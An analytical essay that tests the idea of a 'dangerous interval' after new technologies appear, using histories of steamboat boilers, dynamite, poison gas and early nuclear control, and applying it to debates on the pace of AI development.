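# The dangerous interval after powerful technologies first appear: historical patterns

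## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The dangerous interval of a technology is the period after it first works when the risk of serious harm from it is higher than it later becomes. Many writers think powerful technologies usually have one, because people gain a new power before they have learned to handle, share or restrain it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to AI. He borrows a question from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence". The metaphor makes the hopeful assumption that the danger will pass, since adolescents normally grow up. The historical record of dangerous technologies offers a partial test of that assumption.

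The claim is that a powerful technology is more dangerous in the years just after it first works than it is later. This claim has four parts, and each can be false independently of the others.

The claim has four parts: when the dangerous interval starts, why the risk is high then, what lowers it, and whether it stays low. The claim is wrong about the timing if the danger peaks decades after the invention, once cheap copies have reached careless or hostile people. The risk may rise again after a quiet decade, for example if the number of owners grows from three to thirty.

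A dangerous interval can also be identified only in hindsight, because the definition requires risk to fall afterward. For a technology as recent as today's AI, people can check whether the supposed causes of early danger are present, but not yet whether the danger passes.

### Total harm and harm per use

"More dangerous" can mean more total harm or more harm per use, and one can rise while the other falls. In an invented example, 10 machines kill 1 person a year when the technology is new, and some years later 1,000 machines kill 20 people a year. Total harm has risen twentyfold, but harm per use, measured here as yearly deaths per machine, has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02.

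The rate measures the risk to someone standing next to one of the machines, but the town's total deaths also depend on how many machines there are. The number of machines grew a hundredfold while the rate fell only fivefold, so deaths rose twentyfold. To hold deaths at one a year, the rate would have had to fall to 0.1%. A technology can therefore do most of its damage long after people have learned to use it fairly well, because there is so much more of it.

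Measuring harm per use also requires a unit of use. An inspector can count boilers, but it is much less clear what counts as one "use" of a nuclear arsenal when the weapons sit in their silos for decades. It might be a year of possession or a crisis. And where a single event would be a catastrophe, the overall risk can be high even at a low rate of harm per use if there are many holders. If each holder independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 1% with 10 holders and about 63% with 1,000.

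### Dual use, speed, diffusion and controllability

A dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, compares nuclear, biological and information technology and shows that official definitions differ on what "harmful" covers. The European Commission and the US Code of Federal Regulations contrast civil or commercial uses with military ones, which makes dual use a property of the item itself. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences focused instead on the user, noting that the same biological techniques can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. Analysts at a research center in Maryland went further and included well-meant research that does harm by accident. This broader definition suits a historical comparison better, because one that covered only deliberate misuse would leave out accidents such as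 boiler explosions.

Powerful technologies differ in speed, diffusion and controllability. Speed is how fast a technology's power grows and how soon people start using it after it first works. Diffusion is its spread from the first holder to other states, firms and individuals. Controllability is how far anyone can, in practice, limit access to it or limit its harmful use.

Access to a dangerous technology does not always lead to its use. Harris and colleagues credit deterrence, defense and reprisal with a major role in preventing the use of nuclear weapons for almost seventy years, even though several states had them. They think the same measures are of limited value against biological and computer attacks, because those technologies are widely available and a victim often cannot tell who is responsible.

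### Four causes of early danger

People who agree that the early years are dangerous can have quite different reasons in mind, and the reasons imply different endings.

The simplest explanation is unfamiliarity. Users do not yet understand the technology, designers do not know which parts will fail, and there are no past accidents to learn from. Amodei describes AI this way when he compares training a model to "growing" something rather than building it. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, experience ends the danger, so harm per use should fall gradually as use accumulates, whether or not a law is passed. It should jump again when a new design or an inexperienced owner appears, and accidents should cause more of the early harm than attacks do.

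A temporary lead is dangerous for a different reason. The only holder of the technology may want to exploit its advantage before it runs out, and rivals who fear this may rush to catch up or even strike. This danger ends when the rivals catch up, when the lead becomes too secure to contest, or when the parties reach an agreement. The spread of the technology to a rival could therefore make everyone safer, contrary to what nonproliferation policy (the effort to stop a dangerous technology from reaching new holders) assumes.

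A lead can also allow time for caution, but only while it lasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk from AI very low would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown probably needs international coordination.

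In another case, attackers gain access before defenses exist. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Programmers can use the same ability to repair flaws that intruders can use to exploit them, so much depends on who uses it first. This danger ends once people have installed defenses, and it should return with each new method of attack.

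The dangerous interval may also never end. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term, after a difficult transition in which attackers may adopt tools that defenders are not yet using. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, finds it unclear whether defenders will win that race. Harris and colleagues had earlier judged that both biological and computer attacks are generally easier to carry out than to defend against. The optimistic view looks stronger for software than for biology, because a software repair can close a flaw permanently and be copied at almost no cost.

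The remaining cause is that laws come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, while AI models went within four years from barely writing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software inside the leading AI firms. If late laws are the main cause, the danger ends when a binding rule is enforced, so harm should drop fairly sharply at that point and persist where the rule does not apply. But a legislature may also act after careful firms have already learned from experience and changed their habits, and the law may then be wrongly credited with the improvement.

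### The five dates

Five dates make it possible to compare cases as different as a boiler and a computer worm:

- First working use is when the technology first does its job outside a trial.
- First serious harm is the first event that kills people or does damage on a comparable scale.
- Spread beyond the first holder is when a second state, firm or group can use the technology independently.
- First binding rule is the first rule with legal force, as opposed to a voluntary pledge.
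- Lasting fall in harm is the start of a decline that later years do not reverse, in either total harm or harm per use. The two measures may give different dates.

The order of the dates, and the gaps between them, bear on which cause was at work.

| Main cause | What the dates should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Harm per use falls as experience grows, possibly before any binding rule | Experienced users do as much harm per use as beginners |
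| Temporary lead | The worst risk comes before, or soon after, the spread to a rival; the lasting fall comes later | Risk keeps climbing as more rivals acquire the technology |
| Attackers before defenses | Serious harm comes early; the fall follows the installation of defenses | Harm falls although defenses have not changed |
| Late law | The lasting fall follows the first binding rule | Harm falls just as much where no rule applies |

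Dates can weaken an explanation more easily than they can establish one. If harm began to fall ten years before the first law, the law did not start the decline, but if it began to fall the year after, the cause may be the law or better engineering that arrived at the same time. The cases people remember are also biased toward harmful inventions, because people rarely write about the dangers of an invention that never hurt anyone.

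When a harm is rare, the start of the lasting fall in risk is the hardest date to establish. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is compatible with a very low risk, but a constant 1% chance of use each year would still leave a 45% chance of eighty years in a row without it. A long period without the harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### State risk and transition risk

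Even if the early years are the worst, it does not follow that people should slow down or hurry. That depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a transition risk, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition, while a transition risk comes from passing through a change and depends little on how long the passage takes. Bostrom called the latter "step risk"; *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the term "transition risk" to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

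Asteroid strikes are the standard example of a state risk, one that grows the longer humanity is exposed to it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts them with the creation of the first artificial superintelligence, a single event at which risk would spike and then stop accumulating. Bostrom compared this kind of transition to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

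A hypothetical standoff with a 1% chance of war each year has about a 10% chance of war over ten years and 18% over twenty, so taking twice as long to end it nearly doubles the danger. If a changeover instead carries a one-off 10% chance of disaster, the risk is the same whether it lasts five years or twenty, unless people use the extra years to make it safer.

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have worked out the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the yearly chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe, δ, depend on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk is then the sum, over every level the world passes through, of the danger at that level multiplied by the time spent there:

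X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). The rate of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so faster progress means less exposure at each level. If danger eventually falls toward zero quickly enough for X to be finite, as it would if humanity were in a temporary "time of perils", acceleration improves the odds. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain on the existing path. A temporary burst of speed does not change that, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can if danger is falling toward zero too slowly for X to be finite. Stopping progress is the worst policy in this model because the world then stays at a dangerous level indefinitely. The gain from acceleration can be small, as in one illustration where a ten-year leap forward adds 0.7 percentage points to a survival chance of about 65%.

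The paper gives no general answer for transition risk, because the effect of pace depends on whether several risky developments are more dangerous together than one after another. If two experiments carry the same combined risk either way, pace makes no difference. If running them close together adds danger, slower is safer, and if it reduces danger, faster is safer. Stopping altogether is safest in this version, since the later experiments never happen. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from a world that already contains some risky technology and conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically above zero.

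The case for speed assumes that everything speeds up together, including safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which only the dangerous technology accelerates while safeguards improve on a fixed schedule. Cumulative risk can then go from finite to infinite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero. Laws that arrive late are in much the same situation, because institutions change at their own pace however fast engineers work.

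That is roughly the current argument for slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the transition is dangerous but that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

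Preparation takes time, though, and other risks accumulate in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can wait for a safer operation but may die of the disease first. The paper cites a rule from a 2021 model by Binder that the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has dropped to the level of the background risk. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each further year improves the odds of a safe passage by more than 0.5%.

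Whether the rule gives a good answer depends on the choice of background risk. Bostrom counts the interests of people now alive, so his background risk includes ordinary death from age and disease, and the best delay in most of his scenarios is at most a few years. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity would leave those deaths out. The natural risk of extinction is much smaller, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year. Wars and other technologies add to the extinction risk by an amount nobody knows well, but a long delay can still be worth much more than it is when ordinary deaths are counted.

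Slowing down therefore affects the four causes differently. It helps most when law lags behind the technology, provided legislators use the time. It helps against attackers if defenders get the technology during the delay, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The benefit is less certain for unfamiliarity, because some lessons come only from use. Delay may make things worse when the danger comes from a temporary lead, because it prolongs the mutual fear that someone might act on.

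## Steam boilers, dynamite and poison gas, 1816 to 1997

James Watt was one of the first inventors to urge caution about a dangerous technology. The steam engines that he and his partner Matthew Boulton sold ran at low pressure, 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he expected it to burst boilers. After the partners' patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 essay reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt's warnings and some well-publicized accidents slowed the spread of the new engines in Britain, but did little to slow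 it on American rivers.

### Steamboat boilers

A boiler is a closed vessel over a fire, and it bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what the metal can hold. Early builders used poor iron, and their workmanship was poor. Engineers soon learned a lot about how steam acts in an engine's cylinder, but as Leveson points out, they understood little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They fitted valves to release excess steam and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because the designers misunderstood the cause and partly because crews overrode the devices to get more work out of the engine.

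Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this to the pump that fed water to the boilers, which ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fire going because raising steam again at every landing took time. The water level then fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. River engineers knew that low water in the boiler and explosions went together, but not why. Some had apprenticed for only three months.

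The first deadly explosion came on June 9, 1816, when the steamboat *Washington* blew up on its trial run near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats exploded on western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. The historian Louis Hunter later estimated about 3,270 deaths for the same period.

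The federal government paid for research before it regulated steam boilers. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this the first federal research grant. A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache ran small boilers fitted with thermometers and gauges, and blew up others in a quarry.

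The experiments disproved several popular theories. Bache's team found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further, whereas one respected engineer had held that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. Others had supposed that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler, but it did not. The team also produced an explosion by raising the pressure gradually, although Western steamboat men thought only a sudden surge could cause one. Finally, the team found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy in a safety plug, so that the plug no longer worked as intended.

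In 1836 the institute sent Congress its findings with a draft bill. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, observes that the draft contained all the technological provisions Congress eventually adopted in 1852. Ignorance therefore explains Congress's delay up to 1836, but not the sixteen years after it. Ignorance lasted longer on the rivers, where few steamboat engineers knew of the institute's report until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents put long extracts into a report of his own and 10,000 copies were printed. Apart from its serial publication in the institute's journal, only 500 copies of the original had been printed.

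Congress passed a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law left out nearly everything technical in the institute's draft. Federal judges would appoint inspectors, who only had to judge whether a boiler was fit for use and were paid a five-dollar fee by the owner of each boat they inspected. Owners went to the most lenient inspector they could find, and those whose boats traveled through several districts had many to choose from.

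The 1838 law otherwise relied on punishment. A negligent captain or engineer who caused a death faced a manslaughter charge, but juries were reluctant to convict for carelessness. Prosecutors won nine of the 18 cases they brought in ten years, and six of the nine people convicted later had their penalties reduced or canceled. One of the law's few technical rules may have done harm. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, but the Commissioner's informants thought that opening it by hand could sometimes set off an explosion.

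The Act of August 30, 1852 was much more specific. The U.S. Congress required inspectors to test each boiler yearly by filling it with water at one and a half times its maximum working pressure. The act limited new high-pressure boilers of standard size to 110 pounds per square inch. Owners had to provide a water supply that worked even when the boat was not moving, which addressed the danger at the dock. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. They now received a fixed salary, and they could license pilots and engineers and revoke those licenses. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw them and wrote further rules as problems arose.

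Official figures five years after the act suggested a large drop in deaths, from 1,571 in steamboat accidents in the five years before it to 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors found. The same caution applies to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. It gives a toll of more than 700 from seven explosions in the eight months before the act, but the yearly data of Langlois and colleagues imply only 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

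Those data are the best available, because they cover explosions alone and come with estimates of how far people traveled. Grouped by the law in force, they look like this:

| Western rivers | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829, no federal law | 17 | 88 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
| 1831–1838, no effective federal law | 63 | 735 | 92 | 21 | 246 |
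| 1839–1852, first law | 151 | 1,557 | 111 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, second law | 47 | 578 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

(The table omits 1830, much the worst year for its traffic, because the mileage printed for it is a copy of the 1828 figure.)

Explosions per mile fell from the start, but the yearly death toll rose sixfold over a quarter of a century because traffic grew so fast. This explains much of a disagreement among historians. John G. Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, the standard account, describes an unregulated industry that kept killing people until public anger overcame Americans' resistance to federal interference in business. Langlois and colleagues object that the industry was getting safer all along, and that a boat's boilers were about as dangerous per mile as a car was for most of the twentieth century. Burke's account matches the rising death toll that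 newspaper readers saw, while the economists describe the risk to an individual passenger. Mashaw separately argues, against Burke, that there is little evidence of serious constitutional objections to regulation.

Langlois and colleagues find no effect from the first law, in 1838, once they allow for the existing trend, even though the death rate was more than halved between the years before it and the years after. They do find an effect from the 1852 law. Their projections imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but there were 47. The ratio of projected to actual explosions fell from more than four to one in 1853 to less than two to one in 1860, so the law may mainly have brought forward improvements that were already on the way. Pumps that ran while the boat was docked, clear glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads were all spreading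 around 1850.

Deaths did not fall as reliably as explosions. About 230 people died in the five years after the law and about 350 in the next three. Explosions were no more frequent per mile, so each one was killing more people on average. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded with released Union prisoners, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people.

Inspections, rather than safety devices, seem to have helped. The Treasury backed the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which used a fusible alloy to warn of an overheated boiler, and had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts how engineers denounced it as a "humbug" and a threat to their control of their machinery. The device apparently did not work well, and the engineers' resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. Skilled crews did not guarantee safety either. Scientific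 American's *Steamboat Accidents* reported in 1853 that a burst flue on the *New World* had killed seven people a few months after the law took effect, even though the boat's engineer was one of the most cautious in the country.

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land, and explosions in American factories and locomotives continued. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. Leveson attributes the British figure to the enforcement of high standards, though Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) shows that Britain never set up regular state inspection of land boilers in that century, despite frequent demands for it. Insurers and associations of boiler owners, who had money at stake, did much of the inspecting. Regular expert inspection seems to have been the essential thing, whether a government or another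 body provided it.

Leveson's own interest was in software. Computer hardware had advanced faster than software engineering, much as engines had advanced faster than boilers, and programmers were adopting safety methods without testing the assumptions behind them. In one such method, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. This works only if the teams make different mistakes, and experiments had cast doubt on that. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware safety locks because they trusted the software, and patients received massive overdoses.

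The comparison between boilers and software works well for institutions, because in both fields people have blamed operators for accidents that designers had made likely. It is weaker for the science, because every boiler obeys the same physics. People could learn something about all boilers from a few explosions in a quarry, whereas a flaw in one program may reveal little about the next.

### Dynamite

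Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer form of nitroglycerine, which was far stronger than gunpowder but notoriously prone to exploding by accident. An explosion at his family's works in Stockholm had killed his younger brother in 1864, and shipments blew up in San Francisco and Panama in 1866. Dynamite was stable enough for ordinary workers to carry and store, which made accidents less likely but also made the explosive much easier to misuse.

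Dynamite spread quickly. An American company began producing it under license in 1868, and within a decade Nobel had factories or partners across Europe. Miners, railway builders, quarrymen and farmers all used it, so thousands of sheds held stocks of it and many people knew how to handle it. In December 1875 a swindler's time bomb, meant to sink a ship at sea for the insurance money, went off early on the quay at Bremerhaven and killed about 80 people. Political groups began using dynamite a few years later.

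In February 1880 Russian revolutionaries set off a charge under the dining room of the Winter Palace, missing the tsar and killing eleven others. Irish republicans bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885. In 1886 someone threw a bomb at police in Haymarket Square in Chicago, and seven officers died. Anarchists attacked cafés, theaters and parliaments in France and Spain in the 1890s. In 1910 union men dynamited the *Los Angeles Times* building during a labor dispute and killed 21 people. Outside Russia, such attacks killed few people compared with boiler explosions or wars. The historian Richard Bach Jensen's counts of people killed by anarchists between about 1880 and 1914, by any weapon, are in the low hundreds. Dynamite accidents killed far more. In 1893 a single explosion of a ship's cargo at Santander in Spain killed more than 500 people. The public's fear of bombers was far out of proportion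 to the number of their victims, and creating that fear was largely the bombers' aim.

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) gives the fullest explanation of how an openly sold invention came to arm such groups. Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, distinguishes closed innovation, in which a state develops a weapon in secret and controls who gets it, from open innovation, in which companies and individuals develop and sell a technology for profit. Violent groups rarely adopt the most advanced technology. They pick things that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, useful for many purposes and already on general sale. Dynamite had all of these qualities, and radical papers praised it as the poor man's answer to an army. It also arrived together with the telegraph and the mass-circulation newspaper, so a bomb in one city became news in others.

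Access alone cannot explain the bombings, because people could buy dynamite in most industrial countries by 1880, yet the bombings clustered in a few cities and a few years. Cronin therefore gives politics and publicity a large role alongside supply. Of the four causes of early danger, dynamite best fits "attackers before defenses", although nobody ever found a good defense against dynamite left in a parcel at a railway station. Governments had to focus on the sellers and the bombers instead.

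The British Parliament restricted nitroglycerine in 1869, two years after Alfred Nobel patented dynamite. The Explosives Act of 1875 then introduced licenses for factories, stores and shops, rules for transport, and government inspectors. Both laws were meant to prevent accidents. After police found a secret explosives factory in Birmingham in 1883, the House of Commons passed the Explosive Substances Bill through all its stages in one day. The resulting Act made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the holder could show a lawful purpose. Even so, Irish bombers struck the Tower of London and the Houses of Parliament on the same afternoon in January 1885.

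Their campaign ended that year, partly because informers and a new detective branch had helped the police put many of the bombers in prison. Another reason was that constitutional politics, for a while, offered Irish nationalists more than dynamite did. Charles Stewart Parnell's party won the balance of power in Parliament at the end of 1885, and the Liberal leader William Gladstone came out for Irish self-government.

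France passed harsh laws against anarchist propaganda in 1893 and 1894, and the bombings there soon declined. However, the government's mass trial of anarchists in 1894 mostly failed, and many anarchists were turning to trade unions. Spain went further, responding to an 1896 bombing in Barcelona with mass arrests and torture. An anarchist shot the prime minister in revenge the next year, and bombings continued in Barcelona for another decade. In Russia, the worst violence came nearly forty years after Nobel's patent, around the revolution of 1905. The historian Anna Geifman estimates that terrorists there killed or wounded about 17,000 people between 1901 and 1911, many of them with guns.

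The strongest evidence against crediting explosives laws for the decline in bombings comes from the United States, which had no lasting federal controls on the sale of explosives until 1970, apart from wartime measures. Bombings subsided there too after a bomb on Wall Street killed 38 people in 1920, so the laws were probably not the main cause of the decline elsewhere. Political change seems to best explain why whole movements gave up bombing, while policing explains why particular groups stopped when they did. The laws may have made attacks less frequent and less deadly, but nobody can say by how much, since a determined bomber could steal explosives from a quarry.

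### Poison gas

Governments banned gas warfare before anyone had a workable gas weapon. At The Hague in 1899, states including Germany promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no reason to think gas crueler than existing weapons and did not want to renounce a weapon nobody had yet tried.

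On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it over the French lines. The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, and since cylinders are not projectiles, German lawyers could claim that the attack complied with the letter of the declaration. Soldiers fled, leaving a gap several miles wide in the front. The German command had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves to exploit the gap. Allied reports of 5,000 dead were probably far too high.

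The German lead lasted five months, until Britain used chlorine at Loos on September 25, 1915. In places the wind blew the gas back over British troops. The end of the monopoly made nobody safer, as both sides used gas routinely for the next three years, each citing the other's example. This counts against a simple version of the idea that danger ends once a rival catches up.

Soldiers were using improvised cotton mouth pads within days of Ypres and had effective masks by 1916. Chemists on both sides then looked for substances that could get past the mask, and in July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin. Most British gas casualties came after that. The masks did keep deaths down. Around 4 percent of British soldiers in the gas casualty returns died, a much lower proportion than among men hit by bullets or shells. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers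 in the war, roughly 1 percent of all military deaths, and injured more than a million.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but allowed states to make and keep it. Many states signed with the reservation that they could retaliate with gas, so the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. Italy ratified it in 1928 and used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it, and used gas in China from 1937.

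In the Second World War, the main powers hardly used gas on the battlefield against one another, although they all had stocks of it. Germany's murder of millions of people in gas chambers makes it hard to attribute this restraint to compassion. The competing explanations are fear of retaliation, limited military value, and a moral taboo.

Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for the absence of gas warfare in Europe during the Second World War. In June 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first. The Allies took the threat of German gas seriously enough to ship mustard gas to Italy, where a German air raid on the port of Bari released it among Allied men that December. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but German experts told Hitler that the Allies probably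 had them too. Germany therefore did not recognize a temporary advantage that might have tempted it to use gas.

Fear of retaliation explains other cases poorly. Every army on the Western Front could retaliate with gas from late 1915 onward, and this led to escalation instead of restraint. By 1945 Japan had little ability to answer an American gas attack, and some American planners recommended using gas against the dug-in defenders of Iwo Jima. Washington did not approve it, and nearly 7,000 Americans died in the battle for the island.

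Gas may not have been worth the trouble against well-equipped troops. It depends on the weather, it slows the attacker's own advance, and troops with masks can survive it. L. F. Haber, whose father Fritz had directed the German program, concluded in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986) that gas had been a failure in the First World War, where it was used against trained soldiers with good equipment. It worked very well against Ethiopians who had no masks, and commanders have continued to use it on people without them.

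The political scientist Richard Price argues for the taboo explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He notes that armies that avoided gas were willing to burn cities full of civilians, although the enemy could retaliate for that too. He traces the difference to older ideas about poison as a dishonorable weapon and to the Hague declaration, which put gas in a category of its own when giving it up required no sacrifice. The category survived the violations at Ypres and later. Italy denied using gas in Ethiopia, for example, while governments do not usually deny using artillery. Price also argues that the three explanations are connected, because armies that disliked gas prepared for it halfheartedly, which lowered its military value.

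The taboo did not bind everyone. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas, calling it "absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised against it on practical grounds, mainly that Germany would retaliate. Iraq had accepted the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but from 1983 it used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iranian troops, who had poor protection and almost no means of retaliating with gas. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, but the Security Council did very little. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people, most of them civilians.

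The victims of gas attacks, from Ethiopia to Iran, could not retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation therefore looks like the strongest restraint between well-armed states. The taboo better explains why gas was singled out at all, and why the United States did not use it against Japan. It gave little protection to people whom the attacker considered inferior or whom the great powers did not care to defend.

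The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from April 29, 1997, prohibits making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It also requires members to destroy their stocks and provides for inspections to check that they comply. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but international investigators later found its air force responsible for further chemical attacks.

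### Accident, misuse and state policy

| | American steamboat boilers | Dynamite | Poison gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working use | 1807, Robert Fulton's first commercial boat | 1867 | April 1915 |
| First serious harm | June 1816 | December 1875, counting deliberate misuse | April 1915 |
| Spread beyond the first holder | By 1809, with a rival's boat on the Delaware | From 1868 under license; rival makers by the early 1870s | September 1915 |
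| First binding rule | 1826 in Alabama, 1838 federal, 1852 effective | 1869 in Britain | 1899 |
| Lasting fall in harm | Explosions per mile from the 1830s, with a sharp drop in 1853 | Bombings only: after 1885 in Britain, after 1920 in the United States | After 1918, with serious relapses |

Only boilers followed the sequence people usually expect, with harm first, then knowledge, then a rule that worked. They are a good example of cultural lag, William Ogburn's term for the delay before laws and customs adapt to a material change. For poison gas the order was nearly the opposite. The rule came sixteen years before the first attack and failed when one army saw an advantage in breaking it.

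The difference lies in who did the harm and whether they meant to. Boilers killed people by accident. No owner wanted to lose a boat, so better knowledge helped everyone, and inspectors enforced precautions that most owners wanted in principle but skimped on in practice. Most dynamite deaths were also accidents, which licenses and safer handling could help prevent in much the same way. But the bombers wanted to kill, and better knowledge of explosives did not help stop them. Licenses restricted honest buyers but affected bombers only indirectly.

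Poison gas was an instrument of state policy. Few governments had it, they could identify one another, and each had something to lose, so they could threaten one another and make treaties. But there was no higher authority to regulate them the way inspectors regulated steamboats, and a state that could neither retaliate nor find a protector had only the treaty to rely on.

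## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1968

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so neither Japan nor any other country could retaliate with one.

Officials disagreed about how long this monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the two men also thought the United States could not corner the raw materials. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium ore. The Soviet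 Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to plan the international control of atomic energy. Power plants and bombs use much the same materials, and the committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could catch a government secretly diverting material from plants it ran itself.

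The consultants proposed instead that a United Nations authority own all the uranium and run every plant with a possible military use. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what its owner intended. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a large head start by seizing them if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" material that could not be used in bombs, but this later proved impossible.

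Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it considerably. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (speech reprinted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
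|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | UN authority owns the mines and runs all dangerous plants | UN authority runs dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages once the authority exists | Given up in later stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | No fixed penalty; the spread of plants gives other states time to react | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no Security Council veto | Each state punishes violators under its own law; the veto stays |

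The main obstacle was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw without losing much. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had a reliable way of checking that other countries were not building them. Either government had good reason to refuse if it thought the other might cheat. Baruch concentrated on the veto, but it probably had little strategic importance, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

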